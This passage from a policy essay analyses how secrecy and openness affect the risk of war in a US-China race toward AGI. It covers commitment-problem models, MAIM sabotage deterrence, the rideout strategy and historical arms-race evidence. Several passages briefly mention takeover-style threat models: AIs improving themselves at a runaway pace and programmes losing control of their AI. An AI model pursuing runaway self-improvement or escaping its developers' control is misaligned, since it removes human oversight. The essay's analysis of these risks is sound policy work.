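Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues introduce luck. They also have two states that trade safety for speed, but a state with performance k₁ wins against one with k₂ with probability

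e^(mk₁)/(e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives the stronger state a 52 per cent chance of winning when m is 1 and an 88 per cent chance when m is 20.

In their main example, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, openness is safer when m is below 6 and secrecy is safer when m is above it. At 6, a lead of 0.1 wins 65 per cent of the time. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners gains a state little even if it knows the race is close, and knowing that it is far behind can persuade a weak state to give up. When small leads are decisive, states that know they are level have a strong reason to cut corners. Openness need not add much risk even then, because if luck plays no part, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give almost the same risk at these settings, about 49 per cent, whether capabilities are public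 or secret.

Luck probably matters less as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness is better early in a race and secrecy may be better near the end. Brundage's account suggests that the AI race may already be at a fairly late stage, because developers can improve models quite dependably by adding computing power and data. This counts against telling two hostile states exactly how close they are.

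In the basic version of both models, only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's tests cause one too, as a laboratory's experiments might, states take fewer precautions and the risk rises, whether capabilities are public or secret. More importantly, the disaster in both models is an accident with the new technology, and neither state can attack the other, spy on it or make an agreement with it. The models therefore give a reason to doubt that openness always makes developers more careful, but they don't show that secrecy makes war less likely. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that in models of ordinary arms races, better information about a rival's strength tends to reduce the danger.

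A related model also weakens Aschenbrenner's case for staying ahead. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a hostile laggard with a real chance of winning will cut corners on safety to try to take the lead, and that the shared risk falls if it catches up. The risk is lower if a weak or only moderately hostile laggard stays behind. Closure that kept China slightly behind the United States, but with a real chance of winning, might therefore make China more reckless than it would be if the United States had a large lead or none.

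### Whether a faster race would be clearer

Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection as Brundage, favours a faster race because it would shorten the ambiguous years before AGI, which she calls the "pre-AGI zone". She compares them with 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

Her proposal also depends on enough openness for governments to see a rival's published test results, the computing power it uses and some facts about its models, though not its code or training data. AGI could then help keep the peace by simulating crises. For example, two governments might use compatible simulations to see how the other would probably interpret a blockade, even if each ran its own system. Kreps admits that a state that opened up alone could put itself at a disadvantage, so she suggests small steps that each side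 can check.

Brundage thinks the speed of AI progress itself creates uncertainty. The Cold War superpowers had years to develop ideas about deterrence, negotiate and set up ways to avoid misunderstandings, whereas AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. A six-month-old intelligence report is a poorer guide to a fast-moving rival. He also fears a "flash war", in which automated weapons and advisers on both sides respond to each other before any human leader understands what is happening. A hotline would be too slow to stop it unless governments had prepared for such a crisis.

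Much of the disagreement comes from different forecasts. In 2025, Kreps expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years, which would leave a long period of ambiguity that racing could shorten. Brundage expected AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, and progress in 2026 has been closer to his forecast. If he is right, racing could save little time, and haste would still be about as dangerous.

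The collection's editors ask whether competition will make openness less likely, and events in 2026 suggest that it will. In 2025 Kreps could cite the Trump administration's support for open-weight models as a way for countries to share knowledge about AI. In 2026, as models grew more capable, Washington began to intervene in their release and Beijing drafted export controls. Faster progress seems to be giving both governments more reasons to keep secrets, so the speed and openness Kreps wants may be incompatible.

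### The cryptography findings of 2026

Two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, were each testing unreleased models when their researchers discovered weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. Both confirmed this in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). They had promptly reported the weaknesses to the American government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

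VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that officials and laboratories had been discussing the problem in secret since the summer. He writes that the administration asked the companies to pause this work, and that some intelligence officials feared China would steal it. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, cites the New York Times as reporting that the NSA wanted a small team, working closely with the agency, to do any further research. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported on 8 December that the NSA disputes reports that it asked for a pause.

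Before the companies spoke, outsiders were left to guess, and rumours spread online that Anthropic had broken a major cipher. VandeHei reports that the laboratories had not cracked encryption, though they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, while a joint statement by the NSA and two other agencies found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026).

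An official in Beijing would have had reason to worry, because the NSA had known for months about weaknesses that might help it read other countries' messages, and nobody had said which systems they affected. But the NSA also urged everyone to move quickly to newer encryption that does not share the weaknesses. If Chinese banks and ministries do so, the NSA loses whatever advantage it had over them. The public warning was therefore fairly good evidence of a defensive purpose, though Beijing cannot know whether the agency used the weaknesses before issuing it.

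Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, argued for careful disclosure without slowing research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) holds that testing cryptography makes it stronger. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her point that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. According to EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026), she did not think the findings showed that current encryption was failing, but she urged organisations to prepare faster.

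By her reasoning, secrecy seems useful only for a limited time. If Chinese researchers can find the same weaknesses, hiding the methods only gives everyone time to replace the old encryption. The two companies plan to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027. Withholding the methods until most users have replaced theirs too seems sensible, since publishing them now would immediately help criminals. Hiding the existence of the weaknesses is harder to justify, because defenders cannot hurry to fix a problem they don't know about.

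The episode also shows how secrecy can prevent restraint from influencing a rival. VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If so, the United States has been holding back some of its most capable AI, but China could not respond because it did not know. Beijing learned of it from an American news site, after the fact and without details it could check.

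## From fear to attack: preventive strikes and deterrence by sabotage

A government that fears losing the race for AGI can attack its rival's programme, or threaten to, instead of speeding up its own. The damage to both countries from a war between the United States and China would far exceed the value of any laboratory, so it is not obvious why either would consider one.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by James Fearon, who doubts that AI could undo nuclear deterrence, offers a general explanation of why states fight. Because war harms both sides, two states should nearly always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. They may miss it because each has reason to exaggerate its strength and neither believes the other. They may also miss it when both know all the facts, if one is growing stronger and cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength. This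 commitment problem is the main reason to think that the prospect of AGI could lead to a preventive attack.

### Why a rising state's promises fail

Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, today and tomorrow. One state is declining, and its chance of winning a war would fall from 0.7 today to 0.2 tomorrow. Fighting in either period would reduce its payoff by 0.1. The winner of a war keeps the prize from then on. In peacetime, the rising state proposes how to divide the prize. Both states value tomorrow as much as today.

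If the declining state fights today, it can expect 0.7 in each period minus the cost of the war, or 1.3 in all. If it stays at peace, the rising state can give it at most all of today's prize, which is worth 1. Tomorrow the rising state will offer only what the declining state could get by fighting then, which is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.1 to the declining state, less than the 1.3 it expects from war, so it attacks.

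Both states could do better than fighting. If war also reduces the rising state's payoff by 0.1, that state can expect only 0.5 from fighting. If it gave up today's prize and handed over 0.35 tomorrow, it would end up with 0.65 and the declining state with 1.35. But tomorrow it can get away with offering only 0.1, and the declining state knows this in advance. In Fearon's account, the declining state fights because it fears the peace terms it will later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect anyone to attack it.

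If the war is costlier, at 0.6, the declining state keeps the peace. Fighting today would yield 0.8, while peace is worth up to 1.0, even though the rising state will offer nothing tomorrow because fighting then would be worth less than nothing to the declining state. The break-even cost is 0.4, but it rises steeply if the rival's advantage will last. With ten future periods instead of one, the declining state would fight today even if the war cost it six times what the prize yields in a period.

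In an AI race, the declining state is the one that expects its rival to reach AGI first. The rival could promise not to exploit its lead, but Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, finds it hard to imagine a promise that would still bind a state after it had gained a decisive advantage, since international pressure would no longer work on it. He mentions the possibility of instructing the AI never to help overthrow a foreign government. However, foreigners could not check the instructions given to an AI in a closed programme.

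### When the rival cannot tell what is coming

Fearon's declining state knows how the balance will change. Suppose instead that it sees a chance r that its odds tomorrow will fall to 0.2, and that otherwise they will stay at 0.7. If they stay there, it can count on 0.6 tomorrow. With a war cost of 0.1, peace is then worth at most

1 + 0.6(1 − r) + 0.1r = 1.6 − 0.5r

while fighting today is still worth 1.3. The state attacks if r is above 0.6.

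Secrecy can make an attack less likely when a state is only mildly suspicious of its rival, but more likely when it is already very suspicious. Suppose that rivals of this kind really are about to pull ahead 30 per cent of the time. A state that can see into its rival's laboratories will attack only in those cases. A state that can see nothing has to go by the average, which is below the threshold for attacking, so it never attacks. If the figure is instead 65 per cent, which is above the threshold, the state that can see attacks 65 per cent of the time and the state that cannot see always attacks.

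The threshold rises with the cost of war, reaching 75 per cent at a cost of 0.3. At a cost of 0.4 or more, the state would not attack, whatever it learned about its rival.

Suspicion is likely to grow as AI improves faster. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated in November 2026 that the length of task models can complete half the time doubles about every 3.6 months. It measures length by how long a skilled person would need. At that rate, task length grows roughly tenfold each year, and a six-month-old intelligence report would understate it by a factor of three. METR uses mostly software tasks, so its estimate is evidence of how fast AI is improving rather than of military power.

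### What leaders would have to believe

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables in their framework from a later version of the study: the expected shift in the balance of power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

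They find that the danger is highest if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for the first state to build it. If AI instead spreads slowly through armies and economies, a state that has fallen behind can hope to catch up. Successful secrecy gives rivals less to copy, so a lead lasts longer and looks more like the permanent shift in power that leaders might fight to prevent.

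An attack is more likely to work if AGI depends on a few huge data centres than if developers spread the work over many well-protected ones. Secrecy should help the defender, because the attacker may not know which buildings matter or be able to tell afterwards whether it succeeded.

The consequences for a state that attacks depend mainly on how the victim responds. Secrecy might make them less severe, since a government that had hidden a programme would have to reveal it to complain publicly about sabotage. An attacker could therefore expect the victim to stay silent, perhaps wrongly.

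A government that believes conflict is inevitable also believes that its rival will make intolerable demands once the rival is stronger, so it has less to lose by fighting early. Closed programmes probably strengthen this belief, because officials in one state will hear little from the engineers and officials in the other who do not want a confrontation.

A rough calculation shows how the variables combine. In the example, the declining state loses 0.5 tomorrow if the shift happens. Suppose it puts the chance of the shift at 60 per cent, the chance that a limited strike would prevent it at 50 per cent, and the chance that the rival would exploit its new strength at 80 per cent. Multiplying these figures gives the strike an expected benefit of 0.12, and the state should hold back if it expects a strike to do it more harm than that. If the rival closes its laboratories, and the state raises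 its estimates of the shift and of exploitation to 70 and 90 per cent, the benefit rises to about 0.16. If closure also hid the targets well enough to cut the strike's chance of success to 30 per cent, the benefit would fall to about 0.09. But satellites can find a large data centre, even though they cannot show what its chips are doing, so closure will probably do more to raise a rival's suspicions than to protect the buildings.

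Burdette and Demelash also conclude that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This seems plausible. A state that already has AGI knows that it works, and may have better means of attack and defence than before. A state without it would be attacking a stronger opponent over a technology it had never seen. The finding should worry Americans who assume that winning the race would end the danger, because the United States would then have to decide whether to let China catch up.

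Clark concludes from the study that people who persuade leaders that AI will transform the world may also give them a reason to attack. But leaving leaders ignorant would be worse in other ways, since they could not prepare for accidents.

### Disbelief, retaliation and Taiwan

Leaders may never believe any of this. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them complacent about rogue AI but also slower to start a war over it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writes that, by most reports, Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which using AI matters as much as having the best model, and do not expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. Sceptics could quickly change their minds, however, if a rival's system did something spectacular.

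The practical obstacles look more likely to last. It is unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a national AI programme, and a missile strike on data centres in China or the United States would be an attack on a nuclear power. Training an AI model also appears harmless, at least compared with moving missiles to Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either government going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that appears harmless.

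Yet the United States did risk nuclear war over those missiles. Rendall and colleagues think a government might take such a risk again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's leading AIs were visibly improving themselves at a runaway pace. Openness would not help then, because evidence of that progress would be the reason to attack. They add that war could also start less deliberately, if a state did not know its systems had been hacked and entered a confrontation it wrongly expected to win.

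Taiwan is probably where these fears are most likely to contribute to a war. The island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, China claims it, and the United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would fight to defend it. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would increase existing tensions and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war. If Beijing expected American AI to make the island much harder to take in a few years, it would face Fearon's problem of whether to act now or accept worse terms later. Secrecy about American military AI would force Beijing to guess how long it had to act.

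Taiwan's chip plants give China a separate motive for war. Stopping them would slow a rival's AI programme without a strike on the rival's territory. American export rules already keep many of the most advanced AI chips from Chinese companies, so China would lose less computing power than the United States. But chips already in data centres would keep working, so the loss of the plants would do little to stop a rival that was months from AGI. It would also damage both economies. AI is more likely to be one of several motives for a war over Taiwan than the only one.

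A war over Taiwan might spread to AI programmes. Delaney notes that once fighting had started, attacks on AI sites in the United States would seem less outlandish than they do in peacetime.

### Three ways to avert an attack

Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, sorts the ways to avert an attack on an AGI programme into denial, punishment and reassurance. Denial means making the attack look likely to fail, by hardening sites, hiding them or ensuring the programme can recover. Punishment means threatening to retaliate. Reassurance means making peace more attractive to the would-be attacker, for example through transparency or agreements to share technology.

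In the two-period example, punishment would have to raise the cost of war from 0.1 to at least 0.4. Reassurance would have to guarantee the declining state at least 0.3 in the second period, when the rising state could give it as little as 0.1 without provoking war. Transparency can help a great deal if the shift in power is imaginary, but it cannot provide this guarantee on its own if the shift is real.

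Mueller sees attribution as a serious problem for deterrence by punishment. Everyone would know who had launched a large missile strike, but a covert attack might never be traced to its source. A threat to retaliate therefore deters the largest attacks best, while small, deniable ones remain tempting.

Protecting a programme from attack can also make it harder to reassure a rival. A government that hides its data centres and disperses its researchers makes them harder to hit, but it also gives its rival less evidence that they are not working on a weapon. Hardening data centres may cause less alarm than hiding them, since the rival can see that the programme exists. But the rival still couldn't tell from the hardening whether a site serves a bid for dominance or a commercial cloud service.

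### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes using the threat of attack to keep the peace, through a system called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the condition in which neither Cold War superpower could attack the other with nuclear weapons and survive.

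Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state trying to build superintelligence can dominate everyone else if it keeps control of its system, and puts everyone in danger if it loses control. In their view, other states have reason to fear both outcomes and will sabotage the project before it is finished, so a government that expects this will not make the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues think states are already heading into this situation, and they recommend making it more stable.

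*Superintelligence Strategy* describes escalating responses to a rival's AI project, from covert interference to open attacks on AI facilities and finally wider hostilities. Starting with covert interference gives the rival chances to back down. To limit mistakes, the paper recommends that governments discuss these steps with each other, distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, and build data centres away from cities.

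In a nuclear stand-off, a state that waits will survive as long as its rival fears retaliation, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. Tan finds no such deterrent in an AGI race, because nobody can retaliate against the winner. MAIM's threat of sabotage, if it worked, would provide one by having rivals retaliate earlier, while they still could.

Mazarr objects that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could disarm the other by striking first. Under MAIM, each side has to stay ready to strike first and convince the other that it will.

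In *Refining MAIM*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis sets out what a threat of sabotage would need in order to deter a rival. There has to be a red line that a state cannot avoid crossing on the way to dominance. The deterring state must be able to monitor that line and explain where it is. Its rival must believe that it has both the means and the will to attack, and must expect to lose more from the attack than it would gain by going ahead. Finally, the rival has to base its decision on costs and benefits. Abecassis thinks the biggest problems for MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction) are the red line and the means to enforce it.

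### Seeing the red line

Hendrycks has suggested drawing a red line at the point where thousands of AIs carry out AI research without human help. He expects this stage to last for months before it produces a superintelligence, and thinks rivals could detect and disrupt it. Abecassis replies that this stage might pass too quickly for anyone to respond, and that a red line so close to superintelligence leaves no room for error.

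There may also be no clear moment when a programme crosses the line. AI already helps people do AI research, and its share of the work can rise a little with each new model. A model built to write ordinary software will also be better at improving AI. Even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will do, and they can make a finished model more capable by giving it new tools or further training.

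The usual signs of progress can also mislead a state watching a rival. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that chips and data centres are easier to watch than new algorithms, model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data. American officials said that DeepSeek's R1 model, which needed much less infrastructure than leading American models, had surprised them in January 2025. The United States might also overestimate China's progress. It might see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that China was racing ahead and sabotage what was really a national cloud service.

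The rarer the real danger, the more often such alarms will be wrong. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in any year that a rival crosses the line, and that a spy agency detects 90 per cent of real crossings but also raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of the years without one. Only about a third of its alarms will be real. If closure cuts its detection rate to 60 per cent and doubles its false alarm rate, only about one alarm in seven will be real, and the agency will miss four crossings in ten. A government that wanted to be 60 per cent sure before attacking should not act on the alarm in either case. Its rival could make the same calculation and stop taking the threat of attack seriously.

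A government that expected total defeat might demand less certainty before attacking. AI Frontiers warns that this fear could push each side to strike first. Either side might also spread false information to make its programme look weaker than it was. A rival that discovered this would trust good news even less.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state facing a secretive rival can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, instead of relying on spies alone. Abecassis finds this circular, because the threat is credible only if the state can already see when its rival has crossed the line. The state could instead threaten something else that the rival values, but this would be blackmail over matters unrelated to dangerous AI, and most governments would resist it.

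Delaney thinks a vague line might be enough. NATO has never said exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before an ally shot it down, yet the risk of being shot down probably makes Russia more careful. A state could also show where its limits are by starting with small acts of sabotage and negotiating before it goes further. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands a precise line, but it is less helpful against a closed programme. A NATO pilot can see the aircraft, while a government that cannot tell what its rival has built may not know when to start the warnings.

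A state could learn something about a rival's progress through espionage, but its spies can also steal the methods behind that progress. The rival therefore has good reason to shut them out, even if it has nothing to hide about how far it has got.

### Whether sabotage would be enough

Developers regularly save copies of a model in training. If an attack spoils their work, they can usually return to an earlier copy and lose only the progress made since. Abecassis adds that physical damage would rarely reach all of a country's AI hardware, which is spread across different companies and many sites. He therefore expects sabotage to delay a programme rather than stop it. A state that believed world dominance was within reach would probably put up with a delay.

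Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that deterrence could slow progress on the most advanced systems for a while but not halt it permanently. As algorithms and chips improve and developers learn to spread training over many sites, they will eventually no longer need the huge data centres that make good targets. A delay might still be valuable, since two states that slow each other down are not pushing each other to go faster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry more that the threats could lead to military escalation.

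Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller had raised similar objections in 2025. They argued that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, which makes the threat hard to believe. They also doubted that intelligence on a rival's progress would ever be good enough to justify starting a war. A state that reached superintelligence before anyone struck might be able to block the attack altogether, so the threat could encourage states to hurry. They thought the worst problem was that each side would study the other with an "intensity verging on paranoia", ready to act on ambiguous signs.

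Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also argued, in an April 2025 essay, that mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work. Rendall and colleagues cite the essay to support their doubt that a nuclear power would go to war over a rival's apparently harmless research. Delaney's later review gives more weight to the arguments that sabotage could work. He notes that computing power is still concentrated in fairly few places, and that defending or dispersing it would take money and time, which could let the rival catch up. A model's owners might also be afraid to use it for military purposes if a rival merely claimed to have tampered with it.

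Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into lasting dominance. They argue that states will be tempted to sabotage rivals with or without a doctrine, so governments can only choose whether to manage that temptation. The argument is strong if a rival is close to dominance and others can tell, but it does not address the worry that a doctrine of sabotage would encourage attacks on programmes that threatened nobody. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, with no single moment at which a state could gain total control. At the pace METR describes, though, these steps could still add up to a frightening change within a year.

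Closure also affects which kinds of attack a rival can use. If a country protects its laboratories against skilled foreign hackers, a rival may be unable to interfere quietly, and then has to choose between doing nothing and using more violent means. Delaney therefore suggests that people who want MAIM to work should not seek the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals keep some view of each other's projects and are less likely to attack with missiles. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep powerful AI out of the hands of terrorists, and a laboratory that leaves room for Chinese government hackers may leave room for others. It is hard to achieve both aims without some way to let a rival's officials in while keeping thieves out.

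### How likely the threat is to work

Delaney divides the case for MAIM into three claims. He estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he estimates a 60 per cent chance that it would carry out sabotage that delayed American AI by at least six months. If that happened, he estimates a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these estimates gives MAIM about a 25 per cent chance of slowing American AI in this way.

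The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance that China sabotages the American programme and the United States does not back down. Not all of these cases would end in open war, since the United States might move its work to better-protected sites. But a system meant to prevent a catastrophe is seriously flawed if it is only about one and a half times as likely to succeed as to produce a confrontation between nuclear powers. Delaney's estimates are personal judgements, and modest changes to them matter a lot. If the chance of the United States backing down were 40 per cent instead of 60, confrontation would be more likely than success.

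Delaney gives reasons why the United States might compromise under a Chinese threat and why it might refuse. Most Americans do not regard a decisive advantage as a priority, and would presumably care more about avoiding a nuclear war. China might also offer to limit its own programme in return, which would make a compromise easier to accept. But American leaders might think China was bluffing, as it has issued many "final warnings" with little result, or they might be unwilling to look weak. Closed programmes make a compromise harder, because the United States would want proof that China had stopped too.

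### Riding out a rival's advantage

RAND has since published an alternative that relies less on knowing what the rival is doing. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on the Cold War, when each superpower built forces that could ride out a nuclear attack and still retaliate. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter any military capabilities a rival gains from AI. They aim to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, not to win the race or slow it down.

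Resilience and the countermeasures address both sides of the commitment problem. Resilience makes an attack on American AI less likely to succeed, so China has less reason to try one. The countermeasures reduce what the United States would lose if China reached AGI first, so the United States has less reason to attack China. In the two-period example, if preparation kept the declining state's chance of winning tomorrow at 0.5 instead of 0.2, peace would be worth up to 1.4 and fighting only 1.3. The state could then stay at peace without trusting its rival's promises or knowing exactly how much progress its rival had made.

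Rideout therefore seems better suited than MAIM to a world of closed programmes. Under rideout, a state responds to a false alarm by preparing more, which costs money but does not start a war. The strategy needs no agreed red line, and it would still be useful if Mazarr is right that AI's military effects will arrive unevenly. It also fits his proposal, which centres on resilience and adds good intelligence, steady investment in AI and promises of restraint.

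Resilience has weaknesses too. Countermeasures take time to build, and a state might not be able to prepare for weapons that nobody has yet invented. Resilience also does nothing to stop a reckless programme from losing control of its own AI, one of the dangers that led Hendrycks and colleagues to propose sabotage. And a rival may misread the preparations. Chinese leaders could see an American effort to harden data centres and blunt new Chinese weapons as a plan to finish AGI undisturbed and then attack with less fear of retaliation. China could respond by strengthening its own forces, which would be tolerable, or by acting before the American defences were ready.

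## What past arms races and recent war games show

No state has yet attacked another over AI, so tests of these arguments have to rely on other cases. Major powers have raced each other in ordinary arms many times since 1816, and several states have bombed a rival's nuclear programme or come close to doing so. Researchers have also run war games in which people act out AI crises. These games are weaker evidence, but they deal with AI directly.

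### How often arms races ended in war

Three political scientists tested whether disputes between major powers were more likely to end in war if they followed an arms race. Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, found that they were far more likely to. Diehl (1983), in an article with the same title, examined many of the same disputes and found no clear link. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to resolve the disagreement with a longer list of disputes.

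| | Disputes | Ended in war after an arms race | Ended in war without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wallace** | 99 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| **Diehl** | 86 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| **Sample** | 257 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Wallace fitted a curve to each power's military spending, worked out how fast it was rising just before the dispute, and multiplied the two sides' growth rates. A high product counted as an arms race. But one side can produce a high product almost alone. If one power's spending rises by 30 per cent and the other's by 4, the product is 120, more than the 100 they would score if both rose by 10 per cent. Wallace also counted the world wars pair by pair, so a war between two powers on one side and three on the other counted as six wars. Most of his supporting evidence came from the world wars.

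Diehl could not reproduce Wallace's index and used a simpler rule, which counted two states as racing if both had raised military spending by an average of at least 8 per cent a year over the three years before the dispute. Only 13 disputes from 1816 to 1970 met this rule. With so few cases, the gap between 23 and 12 per cent could easily be chance. But these cases also cannot show that racing is harmless, because three wars in 13 races are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 5 to 54 per cent.

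Sample's figures in the table apply Diehl's rule to three times as many disputes. Of the 53 disputes that followed an arms race, 14 ended in war, compared with about six expected if races made no difference. If the disputes were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance about once in 3,000 tries. But several disputes can lead into the same world war, so the result is weaker than it looks. Sample's later work also found that the link largely disappeared among major powers after 1945. Nuclear weapons are an obvious explanation, and a reassuring one for the United States and China, but researchers have few major-power wars since 1945 to test it against.

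None of the three studies found that arms races made war less likely, the result that people who advise preparing for war to keep the peace might expect. But their method would have had trouble detecting such an effect. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) pointed out in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* that earlier studies could not separate races that deter from those that provoke, because a race that frightens both sides into avoiding a dispute never appears on a list of disputes.

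A study that looks only at disputes can make arms races appear to raise the risk of war even when racing rivals go to war less often. Suppose that 100 pairs of rival states race and 100 do not. Of the racing pairs, 20 have a serious dispute and 4 go to war. Of the others, 50 have a serious dispute and 5 go to war. The study would find that 20 per cent of disputes ended in war after a race, compared with 10 per cent without one.

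Gibler and colleagues therefore began with pairs of long-standing rivals, whether or not they were in a dispute, and looked for conventional arms races between them. They still concluded that races made both disputes and wars more likely. Newer data that partly follow their approach cover 2,324 confrontations between rivals, with war defined as a conflict that killed at least 1,000 people. War followed 20 of the 95 confrontations that came after a mutual build-up (21 per cent) and 180 of the other 2,229 (8 per cent). These rates are close to Sample's, but the measure of build-ups is provisional. The comparison also starts from confrontations again, so it has the same problem that Gibler and colleagues identified.

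A more basic difficulty is that bitter rivals are more likely than milder ones both to race and to fight. In a hypothetical set of 500 disputes, 100 are between bitter rivals and 400 between milder ones. The bitter disputes end in war 30 per cent of the time and the mild ones 5 per cent, whether or not the rivals are racing. If bitter rivals are racing in 60 of their disputes and mild rivals in 40 of theirs, then 20 per cent of the disputes with a race end in war, against 7.5 per cent of those without. The races cause none of the wars in this example, yet the result is roughly the pattern in the real data.

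Comparing rivals only with other rivals reduces this problem but cannot remove it, because some rivalries are more dangerous than others and each is more dangerous in some years. Governments that already expect a war also arm for it. Ethiopia and Eritrea went to war in 1998 after a build-up that arguably began in 1996, but the dates alone do not show whether the weapons led to the war or the coming war led to the weapons. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) replied to Sample that researchers still had to find out whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious. They called for clearer theory and studies that follow rivalries over time.

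The evidence suggests that arms races are a warning sign of war and possibly a cause, though about three-quarters of the disputes that follow one still end without a war. This evidence is less informative about closed programmes. Researchers can identify an arms race only where historians know what each side spent, and none of these comparisons separates races by whether the rivals could see each other's weapons.

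### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Nuclear programmes offer a closer parallel, because governments have bombed research sites over weapons that did not yet exist. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that the decision depended on whether a government believed that the other state would use the bomb, or become more aggressive once it had one. Fear of retaliation or of international condemnation did not explain who held back. They conclude that states will accept serious consequences if they feel threatened enough. Another team reran their code in 2020 and got the same estimate for the effect of past violent conflict. This confirms the arithmetic, but the data can include only deliberations that later became known.

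Fuhrmann's separate survey, *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear sites in states that had no nuclear weapons. Only a handful took place outside an ongoing war. None of the targets was a democracy, although Australia, Britain, France and India all built or considered building the bomb. Fuhrmann suggests that outsiders expect worse behaviour from autocracies, partly because their institutions are opaque. President George W. Bush, for example, gave Iran's "non-transparent" government as a reason to keep it from getting the bomb. By the same reasoning, Washington would probably fear a closed Chinese AI programme more than an equally closed British one.

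Secrecy played little part in the best-known attack. France had supplied Iraq's Osirak reactor for peaceful purposes, its location was widely known, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, had placed it under safeguards. Iran damaged the reactor slightly in September 1980, and Israel destroyed it in June 1981. The inspections had not persuaded Israel that the reactor was harmless, and Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister, said that without the attack Saddam Hussein would have produced "three, four, five bombs".

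Fuhrmann says the raid's wider effect is still debated. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, working from Iraqi sources, later concluded that Iraq had no committed weapons programme before the raid and started a secret one after it, though by a slower technical route. If so, the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb but made Iraq more determined to have one. In the Gulf War ten years later, some Iraqi nuclear sites escaped American bombing partly because the United States did not know they existed or where they were.

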